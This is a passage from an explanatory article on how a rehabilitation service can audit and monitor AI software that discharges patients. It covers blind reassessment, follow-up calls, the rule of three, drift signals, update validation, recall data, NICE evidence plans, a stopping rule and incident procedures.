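Each audited high-confidence discharge represents 4.5 discharges, so the two errors found in that group represent nine. Adding the five errors found among the doubtful cases gives an estimated 14 errors in 1,000 discharges, or 1.4%. Dividing the seven errors found by the 300 discharges audited would give 2.3%, which is too high because the audit deliberately included a larger share of the doubtful cases. An audit of only the doubtful cases would have missed nine of the estimated 14 errors.

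The therapist who reassesses a patient shouldn't know what the software decided. That is difficult if the audit includes only discharged patients, so staff should add some whom the software kept in treatment. Including them also shows how often the software delays discharge needlessly. The therapist should see each patient within about a week, before the patient's condition changes much. Reading the software's record isn't enough, because it contains only answers to the software's questions. If a patient reports that she can lift a pan, the therapist should watch her do it.

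Therapists who audit discharges make mistakes too, and these distort the results more when premature discharges are rare. Suppose 4 of 400 discharges were premature, and the therapist finds all four but also wrongly objects to 2% of the other 396, or about eight. She would report about 12 premature discharges, three times the true number. A second therapist should therefore reassess every patient whom the first considers unready, along with a random tenth of the others, without knowing what the first concluded about each patient.

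### Patients who never come back

Staff should also phone every patient in the audit at fixed intervals, for example at six weeks and six months, because someone who has given up on the app won't answer a questionnaire in it. The caller asks about falls, current function, and any care the patient has sought elsewhere.

A service that counts only complaints and returns will miss most of its mistakes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 discharges were premature, and this is what those patients did next (all figures assumed):

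| What the patient did | Patients | Does the service find out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complained | 2 | Yes |
| Returned to the service | 6 | Yes |
| Saw a GP or paid for private physiotherapy | 9 | Only if it asks |
| Went to an emergency department | 3 | Only if it asks or checks hospital records |
| Gave up | 10 | Only if it asks |

The service would record a rate of 0.8% when the true rate was 3%. If the service made it harder for patients to return, the recorded rate would fall further. Published research has a similar gap. Davies, Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Technologies for Managing Low Back Pain*, found that studies of back-pain tools poorly reported emergency visits and referrals for scans, physiotherapy or surgery.

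Some patients won't answer the phone, and they may be doing worse than those who do. Suppose staff reach 340 of 400 patients and find four premature discharges, a rate of 1.2%. If one in ten of the other 60 had also been discharged too early, the total would be ten in 400, or 2.5%. Staff should call at different times, try a relative if the patient has agreed, and check hospital and GP records where they have permission. The audit report should give the number of patients they couldn't trace.

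### The rule of three

An audit that finds no premature discharges doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly drawn discharges include no premature ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The service can rule out a rate above about 1% after 300 clean cases, and above about 0.3% after 1,000.

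Four premature discharges in 400 audited cases give an observed rate of 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.5%. A result of no premature discharges in 100 cases is weaker evidence of safety because its upper limit is 3%, even though a supplier might prefer to advertise it.

The rule of three applies only to patients whom staff have fully followed up. If 1,000 patients were discharged and staff traced 600, all of them well, the upper limit is 0.5% for patients like those 600 and unknown for the rest. The audit also has to recognise premature discharges. If it detects only half of them, finding none in 300 cases rules out only rates above about 2%. The count should restart after any change that could affect who is discharged, because cases from the old version aren't direct evidence about the new one.

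### Signals between audits

Audits are too small to detect a problem quickly. If the rate of premature discharge doubled from 1% to 2%, the expected number in an audit of 100 would rise only from one to two. Staff therefore need to track signals that change sooner, even though each can have several causes:

| Signal | What a change could mean | What to check first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deferrals | A rise suggests unfamiliar patients or poor recordings. A fall may mean an update has made the software overconfident. | Cases it would previously have deferred |
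| Overrides | A rise suggests worse judgements or stricter therapists. A fall to near zero may mean therapists are just clicking "agree". | Blind reassessment of accepted and overridden cases |
| Re-referrals | Patients are leaving too early, or the route back has improved | Whether the problem existed at discharge |
| Falls | The software is missing risks, or patients are reporting more falls | Falls among patients whom therapists discharged |
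| Readmissions | A cluster soon after discharge is worrying, but many have nothing to do with therapy | The reason and the number of days since discharge |
| Missing data | A camera or app has failed, or patients are too ill or discouraged to take part | A phone call to the patients |
| Subgroup differences | The software is less accurate for one group, or that group has less help at home | A larger audit of that group |

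Staff should express each signal as a rate, such as falls per 100 discharged patients, because a count of 12 falls is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients were discharged. It also helps to have therapists keep making the discharge decision for a randomly chosen tenth of eligible patients, as a comparison group. An icy month should then raise the fall rate in both groups, but a software fault should raise it only among patients whose discharge the software decided.

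Small subgroups need particular care because their error rates are imprecise. If 2 of 40 patients aged over 80 are discharged too early, the rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17%. Staff shouldn't dismiss that result or treat it as proof of a problem. They should audit every discharge in that group, and have a therapist confirm each one, until they have enough cases for a more precise estimate.

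The evidence for monitoring is limited. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) proposes a similar set of indicators, with a person responsible for each, but describes its controls as testable safeguards, not a validated standard. It found little evidence that governance processes reduce harm to patients.

### How drift arises

Software can become less accurate without anyone changing it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term covariate shift for a change in patients' characteristics. For example, a clinic that used to treat people six months after a stroke might start accepting them after three weeks, when scores change much faster. Concept drift is a change in what those characteristics predict. If the local exercise group closes, patients discharged with the same scores as last year's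 patients may lose function sooner.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a prediction model used across the US Veterans Health Administration that produced more false positives over time. In discharge software, false reassurance would usually be worse than false alarms. Suppose a new camera shows the trunk less clearly, which lowers the software's estimates of unreadiness by three percentage points. A patient whose estimated chance of being unready would have been 12% last month now gets 9%. If the software discharges patients below 10%, it discharges her, and nothing in her record looks unusual.

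Updates are common too. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of American radiology devices in which 44.9% had received new software versions. The UK commission wants regulators to approve some planned changes in advance, as the FDA already does, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. Advance approval covers the type of change, so the clinic still has to check how a new version affects its own patients.

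To check a software update, a service can store about 200 past cases with the therapists' reference decisions and run the new version on them before using it. A therapist then examines every case that changes from "keep" to "discharge". Because the cases come from real patients, this check can reveal problems that a supplier's tests on synthetic patients miss. It can't test a new camera, because the stored recordings came from the old one.

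| Change | Repeat validation |
| --- | --- |
| New camera or permanent new position | Same-day comparison of the two set-ups. A therapist confirms every discharge until it is finished. |
| Update to scoring, questions or thresholds | Run the stored cases, then repeat the silent run |
| Update that should affect only appearance | Run the stored cases and require identical results |
| New patient group | Acceptance test and silent run in that group |
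| Loss of a service that patients use after discharge | Review the discharge rule and shorten the interval before the follow-up call |

### What recalls and incident reports reveal

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of the 903 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024 (4.8%) had been recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, so a service that stopped checking a device one year after authorisation would have stopped before more than half of these recalls.

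The risk of recall is highest in the first year after clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recall events among 60 of 950 devices, with 43.4% of the recalls occurring within 12 months of clearance. That percentage overstates the early risk a little, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. The study's survival estimates, which allow for this, put the chance of a first recall at 3.4% in the first year and about another 3.1 percentage points over the next two years combined.

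Both studies linked recalls to weak clinical evidence. In the data from Ren and colleagues, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference was much less certain after adjustment for other characteristics. Among recalled devices, the most frequently reported problems were with how people used them. In a rehabilitation clinic, one such problem could be staff putting a camera in the wrong place.

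AI devices don't seem to be recalled unusually often. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports a recall rate of 5.8%, lower than the rate for non-AI devices cleared by the same route. About three quarters of the devices that Ren and colleagues studied were for radiology, so these rates are not good estimates for rehabilitation software.

A low recall rate can also mean that nobody is finding the problems. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching incident report in the FDA's database and no safety notice in 18 European countries, though searching by name may have missed some. Over 98% of the 943 incident reports about AI devices that Babic and colleagues examined involved fewer than five devices. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't record whether the reporter was a health professional.

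The FDA's categories are also a poor fit for mistaken discharges. Reporters have to classify an event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, but software can discharge a patient too early while working as designed. Reporters might not recognize the resulting harm, such as an arm that never regained its function, as an injury.

Studies before clearance seldom make up for this. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 devices, only three of which had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission. The FDA is nevertheless considering whether to accept more uncertainty before clearing generative AI devices in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. I think that would be a bad trade unless monitoring improves a great deal first.

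Monitoring of AI devices may improve. Schabacker said in November 2026 that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating them in real use and was looking for hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable. For now, a rehabilitation service can't rely on a national database to find out if its software is discharging people too early.

### What NICE asks for on digital back-pain tools

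NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digital technologies for managing non-specific low back pain* is a useful model for local follow-up, though it doesn't cover Flok. It applies to four products that the NHS can use while their makers gather more evidence over about three years. NICE wants these data for each product:

- scores on the Musculoskeletal Health Questionnaire at the start, at 30 days, and at 6 and 12 months, ideally with a general measure of quality of life
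- how many people were offered the tool, started it and stopped, and why they stopped
- GP, physiotherapy and emergency visits per patient at 30 days, 6 months and 12 months
- adverse events, and any updates to the technology
- patients' characteristics, such as age, other illnesses, language and ethnicity

Patients' reasons for no longer using the app are especially relevant to discharge, because a patient whose back is better and one who has lost hope can both stop opening it.

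NICE suggests comparing similar services with and without the tool, or one service before and after introducing it. In both designs, follow-up starts when people would be offered the tool, so the results include those who can't or won't use it. Suppose a service offers an app to 1,000 people, 500 finish the course and 400 of those improve. The company can truthfully report that 80% of those who finished improved, but those 400 people are only 40% of everyone offered the app.

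NICE lists many of the same evidence gaps for Flok and the other research-only products, and encourages centres that already use them to collect data or do further research. The makers of the four other products must report to NICE every year and can lose NICE's recommendation if they don't collect the evidence. So Flok, which makes the most decisions without a clinician, isn't covered by the most detailed data plan. A trust can fix this by requiring the same data from Flok in its contract, plus a blind audit of discharges, which NICE's plan doesn't include.

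### A sample stopping rule

The service should agree on a stopping rule before the software discharges anyone. In this example, staff audit 150 randomly drawn discharges each quarter, and all the limits are assumed. Automated discharge stops the same day if any of these things happens:

- The software discharges someone despite a blocking condition.
- A patient suffers serious harm that a missed red flag may have caused.
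- Auditors find four or more premature discharges in the quarter's sample.
- Staff can't trace at least 85% of the patients in the sample.
- The software, cameras or patient group changes without the required validation.

The limit of four is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. If the true rate is 1%, the rule will stop the software by chance in about 6% of quarters, or roughly once every four years. If the rate rises to 4%, the rule has an 85% chance of detecting the rise within one quarter. If it rises to 2%, the chance is 35% each quarter and about 82% over a year. These figures assume one check at the end of each quarter. Checking the latest 150 cases every day would cause more false alarms.

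This rule suits a service with thousands of discharges a year. A stroke team that discharges 200 people a year has only 50 a quarter, so it would have to audit all of them and would still have too few. Having a therapist confirm each discharge beforehand would take about as much work and could prevent mistakes. For most stroke services, I don't see what automated discharge would save.

### When something goes wrong

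Schabacker advises hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management distinguishes between the authority to override one judgement, to suspend the system across a unit, and to decide that it is safe to restart. In a rehabilitation service, any therapist should be able to do the first two. Restarting should require approval from both the physiotherapist responsible for the service and the clinical safety officer, neither of whom should report to the supplier.

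A workable incident procedure has these steps:

1. Contact the patient and arrange any urgent care. Tell her what happened.
2. Suspend automated discharge if other patients could be at risk. Therapists take over all pending decisions.
3. Save the recordings, answers, software version and decision log before anyone installs a correction.
4. Find everyone else the same fault could have affected, and call them.
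5. Report the incident to the manufacturer, the organisation's own safety team and the MHRA.
6. Correct the fault, run the stored cases again, and restart with a therapist confirming every discharge.

The fourth step, reviewing other discharges, is easy to neglect once the first patient is safe. If a camera slipped on 3 March and staff noticed on 20 March, they should review every discharge between those dates, including those of patients who seem content. If they don't know when it slipped, they should review every discharge since the last date they know it was in the right place.

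In the UK, NICE asks health professionals to report all problems with medical devices to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, but many clinicians don't know that the scheme covers AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. The link to the scheme should be on the same page as the suspension instructions. Staff should practise the whole procedure at least once a year, preferably when the manager is away.

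### Running the service without the software

Software can become unavailable without an incident. In April 2026 NICE removed the back-pain app Kaia from its recommendations because it was no longer available to the NHS. The backup plan has to work for months, because a recall can also last much longer than a typical IT failure. Lee, Kramer and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

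The service needs an up-to-date list of its patients that staff can open without the supplier's software. It should include each patient's contact details, exercises, goals, latest scores and unanswered alerts. The contract should require the supplier to provide this list every week, give notice before withdrawing the product and return the full records afterwards.

Suppose 240 patients are in treatment when the software stops, and each needs a 30-minute review, for a total of 120 hours. If the team can free 20 hours a week, the last patient will wait six weeks. Therapists should first call anyone with an unanswered alert or a recent fall, then patients the software was about to discharge, then those in the early months after a stroke. Everyone else should get a message on the first day with a phone number and advice on which symptoms need urgent help.

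The plan fails if the trust has cut the posts that would supply those 20 hours, or if its therapists have stopped assessing patients without the software. Discharge letters should also give the number of a telephone line that the trust runs itself, because some discharged patients may otherwise have only the app as a way back into care.
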